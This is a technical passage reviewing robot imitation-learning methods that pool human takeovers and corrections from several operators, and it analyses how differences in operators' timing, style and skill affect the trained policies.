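The score is negative if the safety margin *h* shrinks too fast. With γ = 0.1, for example, *h* can shrink by at most 10 percent per step. A car that closes in from 1.00 to 0.97 passes because *h* falls from 0.82 to 0.76, but a car that closes in at the same speed from 0.60 to 0.57 fails because *h* falls from 0.18 to 0.15.

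When the score turns negative, the filter ends the run and deletes the preceding 70 steps, since the car had probably gone wrong earlier. Sun and colleagues tried values from 0 to 100 steps and found that 70 worked best. In a separate test with one expert, the filter removed 22 percent of the corrections when the expert reversed its steering a tenth of the time, and 82 percent when it always did. Policies trained on the filtered data did much better than policies trained on equally large sets made by deleting corrections at random.

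With human operators, a filter like this would probably favor cautious ones. A permissive operator often takes over when the car is already close to the obstacle and still approaching. In the example above, a takeover at a distance of 0.60 could fail the test at its first step, before the operator has had time to brake, and the filter would then discard even a skillful rescue.

### Choosing between conflicting labels

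After filtering, the method looks for situations in which the experts disagree. It compares two laser scans $O$ and $O'$ by their cosine similarity,

$$\Theta=\frac{O\cdot O'}{\|O\|\,\|O'\|}$$

and treats them as the same situation if the result is above 0.95. This measure is quite crude. It ignores overall scale, so two scans count as identical if every distance in one is twice the distance in the other. It can also miss a nearby car. Suppose all 108 beams of a scan measure 5 meters, and in a second scan an opponent shortens seven of them to 1 meter. The similarity is still about 0.98. On a real track the longest beams usually point ahead and count for most, so a car directly in front would be easier to detect than this example suggests.

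Within each group of similar situations, each sample's total is its normalized safety score plus its normalized speed. The action with the highest total then replaces all the other actions in the group. Suppose one expert brakes behind the opponent and scores 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for speed, while another pulls out to overtake and scores 0.5 and 0.8. Overtaking has the higher total, 1.3 to 1.1, but if safety counted double, braking would have the higher total, 2.0 to 1.8. Sun and colleagues mention that engineers could change these weights to suit their preferences, so the engineer decides how cautious the policy should be.

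The resulting policy collided in 21.2 percent of test races and overtook in 78.1 percent. The experts collided in 29.1 to 40.1 percent and overtook in 59.4 to 70.6 percent, so the policy did better than any of them on both measures. The experts tended to crash in different parts of the track, and picking the best label in each situation let the policy combine the parts that each expert drove well.

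The comparison with other training methods is harder to interpret. MEGA-DAgger did about 45 percent better than HG-DAgger and about 15 percent better than HG-DAgger with the filter (probably percentage points, since the paper calculates its other improvements that way). But both baselines learned from a single expert, so the last 15 points could come from having five experts or from resolving their conflicts. A test of different similarity thresholds is more informative. A threshold of 0.95 gave better results than a threshold of 1, which turns conflict resolution off, and this suggests that resolving conflicts helps. Even so, performance peaked after about 300 training runs and then declined. Sun and colleagues suspect that bad data kept getting through and accumulating.

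Conflicts between human supervisors would be harder for this method to handle than random steering errors. If one person always overtakes on the left and another on the right, both can be equally safe and fast. The method still keeps only one label per group, so small differences in score could lead it to select the left label in one group and the right label in the next. The policy might then start to overtake on one side and swerve to the other.

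### Robots that choose when to ask

Two related experiments did use human corrections, but the robots determined when to request them. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies how to divide a few supervisors among many robots. The system gives every robot a priority at each step and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest priority. The proposed scheme usually puts stuck robots first, then robots with an uncertain policy, then robots at risk of getting stuck.

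In the underlying model, all supervisors act identically. This was true in the simulations, where 10 copies of a trained program helped 100 robots, but not necessarily in the physical test, where two people used the internet to help four robot arms push cubes to a target. Each correction was a push in one of four directions. The proposed scheme beat the alternatives by only a small margin, and Hoque and colleagues suspect that variety in the human corrections was part of the reason. When the choice is among four pushes, their system measures uncertainty by the entropy of a single network's output, which is highest when the network gives all four the same probability. If a cube has to move up and to the right, one person may push it up first and another may push it right first. The network may then learn to give both pushes a similar probability. The system counts this as uncertainty even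 though both pushes are fine, so the robot requests help it doesn't need.

Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *IIFL*, drop the assumption that supervisors act alike, though they still assume that each one acts optimally or nearly so. They use an energy-based policy. Instead of outputting an action directly, it takes a situation and a possible action, and outputs a number called the energy, which is low if the action resembles what supervisors did there. The energy *E* defines a probability for every action:

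$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{e^{-E(s,a)}}{Z(s)}$$

$Z(s)$ scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In training, the network learns to give each recorded action a lower energy than several alternatives. To act, the robot starts from random actions and adjusts them in 100 small steps to lower their energy. If an arm can pass a post on either side, both routes can have low energy while the path between them, which hits the post, has high energy.

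To decide when to request help, the system trains two copies of the policy on different samples of the data and compares their whole distributions instead of single actions. It uses the Jeffreys divergence, which adds up the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

$$D_J(\pi_1\|\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_1}[E_2-E_1]+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_2}[E_1-E_2]$$

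The first direction on its own would contain the extra term $\log Z_2-\log Z_1$, and the second would contain its negative. These terms cancel, which is useful because $Z$ is very slow to compute.

Suppose there are only two actions, left and right. If both copies give both actions an energy of 0, the divergence is 0, even if one copy happens to pick left and the other right. If the first copy gives left an energy of 0 and right an energy of 3, and the second copy does the opposite, the divergence is about 5.4. The robot requests help only in the second case, where the copies have learned different things.

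A simple simulation shows why the robot needs both corrections and a policy that can represent several actions. A robot had to pass above or below an obstacle, then travel down a corridor where wind pushed it off course. The training demonstrations used both routes but contained no wind. Ordinary behavior cloning averaged the two routes and got stuck at the obstacle. An energy-based policy without corrections got past the obstacle but could not recover from the wind. With corrections, the energy-based policy reached the goal in all 100 attempts.

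### Cube stacking and block pushing

In the cube-stacking simulation, 10 scripted supervisors in four groups helped 100 robot arms. Each group gripped the cube in a different orientation. The fleet using IIFL completed an average of 26.7 stacks, compared with 7.0 for a similar system with ordinary policies.

The researchers froze the policies after the initial demonstrations, so the supervisors helped the robots finish the task but the policies learned nothing from the corrections. This experiment therefore provides no evidence about training on pooled corrections. Energy-based policies completed no stacks either without help or when the system sent the same amount of help to random robots, so much of the benefit seems to come from requesting help at the right moments. With two groups of supervisors instead of four, the gap was smaller and much less certain, at 17.7 ± 11.1 stacks against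 9.3 ± 4.7.

The block-pushing experiment did pool human corrections. Two people supervised four real robot arms that pushed a cube around a square obstacle. When both ways around were equally long, one person always went clockwise and the other counterclockwise. Each trial lasted 150 steps, and the results are averages over three trials:

| Policy | Learned from corrections | Successes | Collisions that needed a reset |
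|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 2.0 | 51.0 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 7.0 | 47.3 |
| Energy-based | No | 20.3 | 35.3 |
| Energy-based | Yes | 36.3 | 37.0 |

With corrections, the energy-based policy had 36.3 successes and the ordinary policy had 7.0. Without corrections, the energy-based policy had 18 more successes than the ordinary one. Corrections added 16 successes for the energy-based policy and 5 for the ordinary one, as we would expect if the ordinary policy averages clockwise and counterclockwise pushes into a push toward the obstacle. However, no trial had both people go the same way around for comparison. In simulations where all the supervisors acted alike, energy-based policies also did as well as or better than ordinary ones on most measures, so some of the gain may be unrelated to the two routes.

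The disagreement was also about as mild as it could be. Both people took the shorter way whenever there was one, so they would usually have agreed again after the first push or two. An operator who went clockwise from every position would have created conflicts along the whole path.

The method is also slow. Choosing actions for a simulated fleet of 100 robots took about half a second, 82 times as long as with ordinary policies. That is fast enough for pushing a block one step at a time, but an arm that needs 20 commands per second would have to plan many of them at once.

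### Two good routes and two takeover thresholds

An energy-based policy can keep the clockwise and counterclockwise routes apart, but this ability doesn't settle whether the robot should correct a small drift or carry on. With enough data, any policy that can represent several actions will approximately reproduce the mixture it was trained on:

$$p(a|s)=\sum_k w_k(s)\,p_k(a|s)$$

Here $p_k(a|s)$ is the distribution of actions recorded in situation *s* on operator *k*'s shifts, and $w_k(s)$ is those shifts' share of the training weight in that situation. The formula does not depend on how well the actions turned out.

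That doesn't matter for the block, because both routes reach the target. With the drifting coffee pod, a method that also imitates the robot's own actions learns only how often operators responded cautiously or permissively. The probability of a correction then depends on which operators worked more hours and how the engineers weighted the samples.

The right response depends on what would happen without a correction and how much time would be lost. Suppose the pod recovers on its own 90 percent of the time, and a correction takes two seconds. If a jam takes 10 seconds to clear, letting the robot continue loses an average of one second, so the permissive operator is right. If a jam breaks the holder and stops work for an hour, the average loss is six minutes, and the cautious operator is right. The recorded drift and the two responses are the same in both cases.

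The permissive operator's recordings are especially useful for estimating that 90 percent, because they show whether the pod recovers. A policy that only imitates actions doesn't use this information, but a method that also learns from outcomes could.

The divergence works well when there are two good routes, but it may hide this kind of conflict between operators. If both copies of the policy learn that half of the recordings correct the drift and half don't, their distributions agree and the divergence is close to zero. The robot then won't request help, although the operators disagree about what it should do. Disagreement among ordinary policies is a worse measure of uncertainty, but it might detect the conflict.

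This problem could not arise in the IIFL or Fleet-DAgger experiments. Both methods add only human actions to the training data, so the robot's decision to continue never becomes a training target. The robots also chose when to request help, so the same rule for when to ask applied to every supervisor.

### Fleets that pool takeovers chosen by people

Some newer systems do pool corrections from operators who decide for themselves when to take over. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, operators watched a fleet of two-armed robots and took over when necessary, and their corrections were used to train one policy per task with HG-DAgger. This raised the average success rate on five tasks, including folding a T-shirt and packing a phone box, from 36.3 to 81.0 percent in tests on two robots that had supplied no training data. Six people who did the tasks by remote control also succeeded about 81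 percent of the time.

This shows that pooling can work in practice, but not how much differences between operators reduce performance. On the three harder tasks, corrections from a single robot could leave the policy worse than before. The researchers suggest that the policy may have overfitted to that robot's surroundings and its operator's behavior. This would be an argument for pooling, but larger fleets also brought more robots and, because collection time per robot stayed the same, more data.

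Adding robots didn't always help. Success leveled off on phone charging and phone packaging, and fell on stool assembly. One explanation the researchers give is that people can monitor only so many robots. An operator watching more robots would also notice trouble later, and could start to behave like a permissive operator without any change in judgment. Conflicts between operators could produce the same decline, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

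The training procedure may also have hidden some conflicts because it skips samples with unusually large training errors, which made up about 5 to 10 percent of the samples the researchers inspected. An operator with a rare but valid style would probably produce more of these samples. The researchers point out that a large error doesn't prove the human action was wrong.

*SOP* (2026) describes a similar system in which 10 robots learned to restock shelves, fold laundry and assemble boxes. After three hours with HG-DAgger, the shared policy succeeded 94 to 98 percent of the time. In a separate restocking test, the success rate after three hours was 80.5 percent with one robot, 88.7 percent with two and 92.5 percent with four.

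The larger fleets again collected more data in the same time. A fairer comparison uses the total robot time needed to reach 80 percent success:

| Robots | Minutes to reach 80 percent | Total robot minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173.6 | 174 |
| 2 | 126.5 | 253 |
| 4 | 71.7 | 287 |

Four robots reached that point much sooner, but used about 65 percent more robot time. Mixing data from different people and workstations may explain some of the increase. Delayed training could also have contributed, since the computers had less time to learn from each minute of data. We can't separate these explanations because the results are broken down by number of robots, not by operator.

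*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang et al., 2026) separates the decision to take over from the correction itself. One person walks among 12 robots, resets the scenes and signals when a robot needs help. A second, specially trained person then corrects that robot remotely. A learned model can also trigger takeovers. The researchers chose this arrangement to save labor, and policies reached 80 to 95 percent success on four tasks. Because each role has only one person, all human takeover decisions follow one person's threshold and all corrections come from another person. This avoids conflicts between operators' styles, but a second shift with different people could bring them back.

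Even takeovers from one person can vary in quality. *ROVE* (2026) treats human corrections of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad actions because these robots are hard to steer. IIFL's assumption that every supervisor is nearly optimal would fit such corrections poorly.

The table compares the experiments on the three conditions for a test of pooling:

| Experiment | One policy trained on several supervisors' corrections? | Did people choose when to take over? | Did their thresholds differ? |
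|---|---|---|---|
| Mandlekar and colleagues, coffee machine | No, one policy per operator | Yes | Not measured |
| Teegavarapu and colleagues, simulated arm | No, one policy per operator | Yes | Not estimated for each person |
| Sun and colleagues, racing | Yes | No, programs did | No sign of it |
| Hoque and colleagues, block pushing | Yes | No, the robots asked | No, one rule for all |
| Datta and colleagues, cube stacking | No, policy frozen | No, the robots asked | No, one rule for all |
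| Datta and colleagues, block pushing | Yes | No, the robots asked | No, one rule for all |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Yes | Yes | Not measured |
| *SOP* | Yes | Yes | Not measured |
| Zhai and colleagues, 12 robots | No, one person made the corrections | Yes, along with a learned model | No, one person decided |

The two-person setup used by Zhai and colleagues would be a good basis for the missing experiment. A cautious person and a permissive one could take turns deciding when a robot needs help, with the learned model switched off, while the same remote operator makes every correction. Researchers could then train one policy on the data from each person's shifts and a third on half of each person's data, keeping the total amount of data constant. If the third policy did worse than both of the others, the difference in timing would be the likely cause, since one operator made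 all the corrections.

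## Policies and takeover models that use the operator's identity

A deployment log can easily record who was supervising the robot at each moment, but the methods described so far mostly ignore this. The simplest way to use it is to give the policy an extra input, a code $z_k$ for operator *k*, and to train it on

$$\min_\theta \sum_k \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_k}\,\|\pi_\theta(s,z_k)-a\|^2$$

where $D_k$ is that operator's data. The code can be a name in a text prompt, or a short vector of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. When the robot later works on its own there is no operator to look up, so an engineer sets the code to one value and leaves it there.

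### Separate labels, but a choice to make

*Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) mentions two equally good ways to reach for an object: down and then across, or across and then down. Suppose each of two operators always uses one of them. From the same starting point, one recorded action is 1 cm down and the other is 1 cm sideways. Without a code for the operator, a policy that outputs a single action learns to move half a centimeter down and half a centimeter sideways, a diagonal that neither operator used. Adding the code gives the two actions different inputs, so the policy can match both. The operators still share the rest of the network, so the policy can use all the data to learn what they do alike, such as closing the gripper.

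The engineer's choice between these two codes hardly matters, but it does matter for the drifting coffee pod. With a method like IWR, one code goes with the early correction and the other with more drift and a late rescue, so someone has to decide which behavior the robot should run. A single code also ties each operator's timing to that operator's corrections, so if the permissive operator makes the better corrections, no setting combines them with the cautious operator's timing.

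### A test on folding T-shirts

The most direct test of this design used full demonstrations, not takeovers. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained on many operators' data to fold T-shirts with a two-armed robot, with the operator's ID added to the text prompt. The researchers then ran the same policy with different IDs. Operator 0's demonstrations lasted 59 seconds on average, while operator 1 took 205 seconds and folded less neatly. The researchers also trained one policy on everyone's data without IDs and another on operator 0's data alone. Each version had ten attempts on two unfamiliar shirts, with a limit of 390 seconds.

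| Training data | ID at test time | Average score out of 5 | Completed | Fold quality (high/medium/low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, no IDs | None | 3.8 | 4 of 10 | 2/2/0 |
| Operator 0 only | None | 3.3 | 2 of 10 | 1/0/1 |
| Everyone, with IDs | Operator 0 | 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 4/3/1 |
| Everyone, with IDs | None | 4.4 | 6 of 10 | 1/4/1 |
| Everyone, with IDs | Operator 1 | 4.0 | 5 of 10 | 1/1/3 |

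The order is what we would expect, but ten attempts are too few to make most of these comparisons reliable. If the choice of ID made no difference, a gap as large as 8 completions against 5 would turn up about a third of the time. Allshire and colleagues conclude that training with IDs helps even if nobody uses them at test time, but their evidence for this is even weaker, at 6 completions against 4.

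Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between 8 completions and the 2 by the policy trained on operator 0 alone. That policy had 1,183 demonstrations, and the researchers stopped its training early because it overfitted. Data from the other operators apparently helped the robot even when it was imitating operator 0.

The robot also learned each operator's standards. With operator 0's ID, it often went back to re-flatten a partly folded shirt, while with operator 1's ID it moved on more readily. It did not copy operator 1's slowness, though. Attempts averaged 277 seconds with operator 1's ID and 237 with operator 0's, but more of the attempts with operator 1's ID failed. If every failed attempt ran to the time limit, the successful ones took about 164 seconds with operator 1's ID and 199 with operator 0's.

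### Operators with little data, and new ones

Operator 1 contributed 226 demonstrations. An operator who has taken over five times gives training much less to work with, and the network may simply memorize those five corrections. A common statistical remedy is to pull each person's estimate toward the group average:

$$\hat x_k=\bar x+\frac{n_k}{n_k+m}\,(x_k-\bar x)$$

Here $x_k$ could be how much operator *k* oversteers, judged from their own $n_k$ corrections, and $\bar x$ is the average over all operators. The constant *m* is large if single corrections are noisy compared with the differences between operators. A new operator's estimate starts at the average. With *m* = 20, five corrections move it a fifth of the way to the operator's own figure, and 80 corrections move it four fifths of the way.

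*Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) treats new people in much the same way. In the study, 34 participants watched the same 12 recordings of a simulated car and turned a steering wheel to show what it should have done. A planning program calculated the right steering for every moment. The researchers then trained a network that takes a stretch of someone's steering and that person's code, and predicts the difference between that steering and the planner's. Subtracting the predicted difference from the person's steering gives a cleaned-up label.

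On a recording held out of training, this improved the labels by 63 percent. The codes correlated at about 0.7 with how much people over- or understeered, and about as strongly with how late they steered. The codes did not correlate significantly with driving or gaming experience. For a new person, the plan is to freeze the network and adjust the code, starting from the average code and using that person's steering on the same recordings.

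This code describes skill rather than preferred method, because the planner's route counts as the only right one. A driver who prefers the scenic route would look like a bad driver, and Schrum and colleagues leave that problem to future work. The 2021 study also didn't train a car on the labels. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) presents a later system that predicts a person's errors while they teach, without needing the right answers.

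A policy can also learn to work without the operator's ID. Allshire and colleagues included the ID in only about a fifth of the examples during pretraining, so an input without it is normal for the policy. Omitting the ID is probably the safest setting for an operator nobody has data on.

### A separate parameter for when to take over

Modeling takeover data requires at least two quantities per operator: a code for how they act and a parameter for when they step in. An engineer could then combine one operator's method with another's timing. The takeover model in *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık) has an obvious place for the timing parameter.

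In their model, the operator has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so the decision depends on what they expect the robot to do. Call this expectation $\hat\pi$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be how well things go after action *a* in situation *s*. An operator who would choose action *a* takes over with probability

$$\Phi\big(Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[Q(s,a')]-c\big)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The constant *c* is the effort of taking over. The probability of a takeover therefore exceeds one half only if the operator's own action beats what they expect from the robot by more than *c*.

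Nobody knows *Q*, so Korkmaz and Bıyık eliminate it. They assume that the operator chooses each action with a probability $\pi_h(a|s)$ proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. The difference between two *Q* values is then the difference between two log-probabilities, and the overall chance of a takeover is

$$p(\text{takeover}|s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h}\Big[\Phi\big(\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[\ln\pi_h(a|s)-\ln\pi_h(a'|s)]-c\big)\Big]$$

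Suppose the only possible actions for the drifting pod are realigning and carrying on, and an operator would realign 90 percent of the time but expects the robot to carry on. The difference in log-probabilities is ln 9, or about 2.2. An operator with *c* = 1 takes over with a probability of 81 percent, and one with *c* = 3 with a probability of 19 percent. The first operator is cautious and the second permissive, although they agree on what to do with the pod.

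Giving each operator their own constant, $c_k$, would therefore add a personal takeover threshold to the model. Korkmaz and Bıyık use *c* as a single setting and did not test this extension.

A shared *c* could seriously harm training on pooled data because MILE trains the policy on takeover timing as well as on corrections. The policy stands in for $\pi_h$, and half of the training loss measures how well the formula predicts when people take over. If the permissive operator takes over 19 percent of the time but the engineer has set *c* to 1, the formula fits only if that operator would realign the pod about 55 percent of the time, not 90. The formula then represents the operator's patience as indifference to whether the pod is realigned, and this part of the loss pulls the policy toward the same indifference.

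Estimating $c_k$ would not be straightforward either, since other traits also affect how often people take over. With *c* = 1, the chance of a takeover falls from 81 percent to 49 if the operator expects the robot to realign by itself half of the time. It falls to 36 percent if the operator is less sure what to do and would realign only 70 percent of the time. The model implies that unsure people take over less, other things being equal, but novices in the tunnel study took over earlier. The model could fit those novices only with a low $c_k$ or low expectations of the robot. It also uses only the current situation, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot recovers, as Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge.

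### How well MILE works

In four simulated tasks, MILE trained on 15 runs with takeovers and did as well as or better than HG-DAgger, IWR, Sirius and RLIF given the same number of takeovers. But the simulated supervisors took over according to MILE's formula, which gives MILE an advantage it might not have with real people. The other methods also normally start with expert demonstrations, and when Korkmaz and Bıyık supplied demonstrations for a drawer-opening task, the imitation methods became competitive.

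The real-robot test is more convincing. A person supervised an arm as it tried to push an octagonal block through a tight-fitting hole, with three runs per round. MILE reached 80 percent success after four rounds, while the other imitation methods hardly improved.

Ten participants then supervised the same task without instructions on how often to step in, and took over in about 30 to 40 percent of moments. MILE predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always guessing no takeover. The study trained a separate policy on each participant's data, so it doesn't test pooling. Its data would be good for estimating $c_k$, however, because in one part of the study people collected five runs each before any retraining.

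### Learning when to ask

The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) of Cai and colleagues teaches a robot when to ask for help by learning a score for each situation and action. The target is −1 for the human's action and +1 for the robot's action in the same situation, if the two differ by more than a set amount. A second training term carries high scores back to earlier moments, so the robot can ask before it makes a mistake. The robot asks when the score for its action is above the 95th percentile of scores in situations it has handled alone.

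The supervisor in the experiments was a trained program, and Cai and colleagues say they did no tests with people. In the first two runs, the program took over whenever its action differed enough from the robot's, which is close to the rule that AIM then learns. With a budget of 2,000 supervision steps, AIM reached 82 percent success in simulated driving, close to the program's own 84 percent, while HG-DAgger reached 61 percent and ThriftyDAgger 58 percent. In a simple four-room maze, AIM reached 63 percent, HG-DAgger 20 percent and ThriftyDAgger 42 percent. HG-DAgger's budget also had to cover the time the supervisor spent just watching, so it received only about 900 correction steps in the driving task.

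After the first two runs, an operator's takeover threshold hardly matters to AIM, but differences in operators' preferred methods could still cause problems. Suppose one operator passes a post on the left and another passes it on the right. If the robot goes left, the first operator's data give that action a target of −1 and the second's give it +1. The average is 0, which may be high enough for the robot to request help when nothing is wrong. An operator code would separate the two targets. In this case the engineer wouldn't have to choose a code, because the robot could use the code of whoever is on duty.

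### What else an operator code picks up

A code for each operator captures every difference in that operator's data, including differences the operator could not control. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) reports that the robot's build, remote controls and calibration all affect the recorded behavior. In the team's tests, policies still worked when trained on data with mixed calibrations, provided some of the data matched the robot they ran on. When the calibration was wrong at run time, all 30 trials failed.

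An operator code can separate conflicting labels whatever made them different. The cause matters when someone chooses a code for deployment or treats it as a description of a person. If the neatest operator always worked on a robot with an unusual calibration, choosing that operator's code might also select movements suited to that calibration.

The same problem affects takeover thresholds. Suppose operator A supervised an old policy and took over 40 times per 1,000 steps, and operator B supervised a new one and took over 10 times. The fourfold difference could come from the operators, the policies, or both, and no model can separate these effects using only the two numbers. If the operators swap policies, and A takes over 20 times with the new policy and B 20 times with the old one, then A takes over twice as often as B on the same policy, and the old policy leads to twice as many takeovers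 as the new one.

Random assignment makes such swaps routine. At the start of each shift, operators could draw lots for the robot and policy version they supervise. The old version would stay in service for a while alongside the new one, so that it isn't used only on earlier dates. Over many shifts, the differences between robots, times of day and versions average out.

But it doesn't separate how people correct from when they take over. A cautious operator's corrections begin with the pod in the air on every robot and every shift, so a code for how that person acts will partly describe the situations they usually start from. Shared test episodes solve this. To measure timing, every operator could watch the same recordings and mark where they would take over. To measure corrections, they could all take control of a simulated robot from the same saved positions, including some that a cautious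 operator would never have allowed. Schrum and colleagues did this for steering with 12 driving recordings, although people may steer differently when the car doesn't respond.

The T-shirt test has neither safeguard, so operator 0's code may partly reflect which workstation was used or when the data was collected. Allshire and colleagues have released anonymized operator IDs and timestamps for all of the roughly 135,000 demonstrations in their dataset, so others should be able to check at least the effect of time.

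### Conditioning on quality

An engineer who doesn't want to choose a person can give the policy a label for how good an action was. The robotics company Physical Intelligence does this in a large model that turns camera images and a text instruction into movements, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe in *π\*0.6*. They first train a network *V* to estimate the negative of the number of steps left until success, with a large penalty for failure. The quality of an action is its advantage over the next *N* steps:

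$$A(o_t,a_t)=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

Each step has a reward of −1. If the estimated time to success falls by 60 steps during the next 50, the advantage is +10, and if it falls by only 30, the advantage is −20. Actions whose advantage is above a threshold for the task get the label "positive", and the rest get "negative". The policy trains on both kinds of action, with the label as an extra input, and always runs with the positive label.

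For pooled data, this has a big advantage over an operator code. The robot's uninterrupted actions are labeled by estimated progress, not by whether anyone took over, so a permissive operator's failure to intervene no longer counts as approval. Operators still influence the estimate, because *V* learns from whole runs, including the parts a person controlled. If a skilled operator always fixes the drifting pod within two seconds, *V* will treat drifting as only a small setback.

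Human corrections skip this test and all get the positive label. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts "always provide good corrective actions", but note in the same paper that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. In the 2026 conference version, they keep the rule for all corrections the operator saves. They compare it to DAgger, which also treats the expert's actions as right, and list the rule among choices that worked but may not be the best.

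The rule assumes that operators are equally skilled. It would often have been wrong for the participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, because many of their takeovers set the robot back. Physical Intelligence's operators are presumably better, but a team that pools data from beginners would be labeling their mistakes as good examples for the policy. The label also doesn't distinguish between methods, since passing the post on the left and on the right can both be labeled positive.

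The results are strong but provide little evidence about this rule. Training on the robot's own experience and on corrections more than doubled successes per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved failures. For assembling boxes, each round used 600 runs without takeovers and 360 with them. On T-shirts, two rounds without corrections still increased successes per hour by 50 percent. Amin and colleagues did not compare the rule with labelling corrections by their estimated advantage. Labelling them this way would be easy to try on existing data and would show how many of each operator's corrections fail the test.

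### Helping operators instead of identifying them

*Adaptor* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) addresses differences between operators by helping the person steer, without using an operator code. The operator begins a movement, and the robot works out what they want and finishes the task. During training, the researchers add random noise to expert movements to imitate other people's habits, then keep only the key points of each path. In two simulated tasks, a moderate amount of noise worked best. With almost none, the model overfitted to the demonstrator's style.

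Eleven participants tested Adaptor on six tasks after a randomly assigned 30, 60 or 120 minutes of practice. With ordinary remote control, the success rate was 38 percent in the group with the least practice and 83 percent in the group with the most. With Adaptor, the rates were 83 and 95 percent. Liu and colleagues also report that the standard deviation fell from 22.1 to 5.7 points, but these are the standard deviations of the three group averages. They show that practice mattered less with Adaptor. They don't measure how much people with the same practice differed.

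Adaptor's success rates measure how well a person and a robot work together, so they aren't evidence about policies trained on pooled corrections. A team could use such a system to collect corrections, and a beginner's data might then look much more like an expert's. The system would need changes first, because the operator can't step in once the robot starts finishing the task, which made participants feel less safe.

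## Weighting each operator's corrections

An operator code keeps people's corrections apart, but someone then has to choose whose behavior the robot copies. An engineer can instead train a single policy and give some operators' corrections more influence than others. The behavior-cloning loss then becomes

$$\min_\theta \sum_k w_k \sum_{(s,a)\in D_k}\|\pi_\theta(s)-a\|^2$$

where $D_k$ contains operator *k*'s corrections and $w_k$ is that operator's weight.

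### Three ways to weight operators equally

Suppose a cautious operator takes over 40 times for 5 steps each, and a permissive operator takes over 10 times for 30 steps each, because a jammed pod takes longer to fix than a drifting one. They record 200 and 300 correction steps. "Equal" weights can then mean three different things:

| What counts equally | Cautious operator's share | Permissive operator's share |
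|---|---|---|
| Each time step | 40% | 60% |
| Each takeover | 80% | 20% |
| Each operator | 50% | 50% |

Weighting every step equally favors operators whose corrections take long, including those who are slow because they are clumsy. Weighting every takeover equally favors operators who take over often, whether or not the robot needed it. Weighting every operator equally can make a few corrections very influential. If a third operator recorded only 20 correction steps, each would count ten times as much as one of the cautious operator's steps.

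Real operators can differ by about this much. In *I3L*, three operators each recorded 25 episodes per round, and human control took up 11.8, 19.9 and 14.7 percent of their recordings over all three rounds. If the recordings were equally long and each step had equal weight in the pooled data, the second operator would supply 43 percent of the corrections.

Papers also use "uniform" to mean different things. In *Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024), a method for weighting sources of robot data, weights are uniform when every time step counts equally. In *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026), a version of the same method that needs less compute, they are uniform when every source counts equally.

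Whatever the weights, they matter most where operators' corrections overlap. A very flexible policy trained with the loss above would output

$$\pi(s)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,n_k(s)\,\bar a_k(s)}{\sum_k w_k\,n_k(s)}$$

where $n_k(s)$ is the number of corrections that operator *k* made in situation *s*, and $\bar a_k(s)$ is their average. If only one operator ever corrected the robot in that situation, the weight cancels out. (A real network shares parameters across situations, so the weight would still have some effect.) Cautious corrections mostly begin with the pod in the air and permissive ones with the pod at the rim, so changing the balance between the two operators may do less than an engineer expects.

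### Estimating expertise from the data

Teams rarely know how much weight each person deserves. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, propose a method called ILEED that learns the weights and the policy together. It needs to know who recorded what, but not who is good. Operator *k*'s expertise in situation *s* is

$$\rho_k(s)=\sigma\big(\langle f(s),\omega_k\rangle\big)$$

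The vector *f(s)* describes how much each of several skills matters in the situation, and $\omega_k$ describes how good the operator is at each skill. The method learns both vectors, so nobody names the skills. The function σ turns their product into a number between 0 and 1.

ILEED assumes that every operator follows the same ideal policy with some noise. When there are only a few possible actions, an operator with expertise 0.7 follows the ideal policy 70 percent of the time and picks at random otherwise. For continuous movements, lower expertise means a wider spread around the ideal action. If the policy has a single most likely action μ(s) with variance σ², the part of the loss that depends on expertise is

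$$\frac{\rho_k\,(a-\mu(s))^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{1}{2}\ln\rho_k$$

The loss is a squared error weighted by expertise, plus a logarithm that stops the method from setting every weight to zero. For a given policy, the best weight is inversely proportional to the operator's average squared distance from the policy's action. If one operator's corrections scatter by 2 mm around that action and another's by 4 mm, the first operator gets four times the weight.

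On robomimic's Square task, Beliaev and colleagues compared ILEED with the published results for the policy with memory. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Operators | Policy with memory | ILEED | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3 | 46.7 | 7.4 |
| Okay | 45.3 | 53.3 | 8.0 |
| Better | 66.0 | 72.7 | 6.7 |
| Worse and Okay | 55.3 | 59.3 | 4.0 |
| Worse and Better | 73.3 | 77.3 | 4.0 |
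| Okay and Better | 74.0 | 77.3 | 3.3 |
| All six | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |

ILEED did at least as well on every set. Its gain was largest within groups of operators with similar experience and disappeared with all six operators. If the gain came from recognizing weaker operators, we would expect it to be largest when skill varies most. Operators within a group can also differ in skill, but some of the gain may come from other differences between the two implementations.

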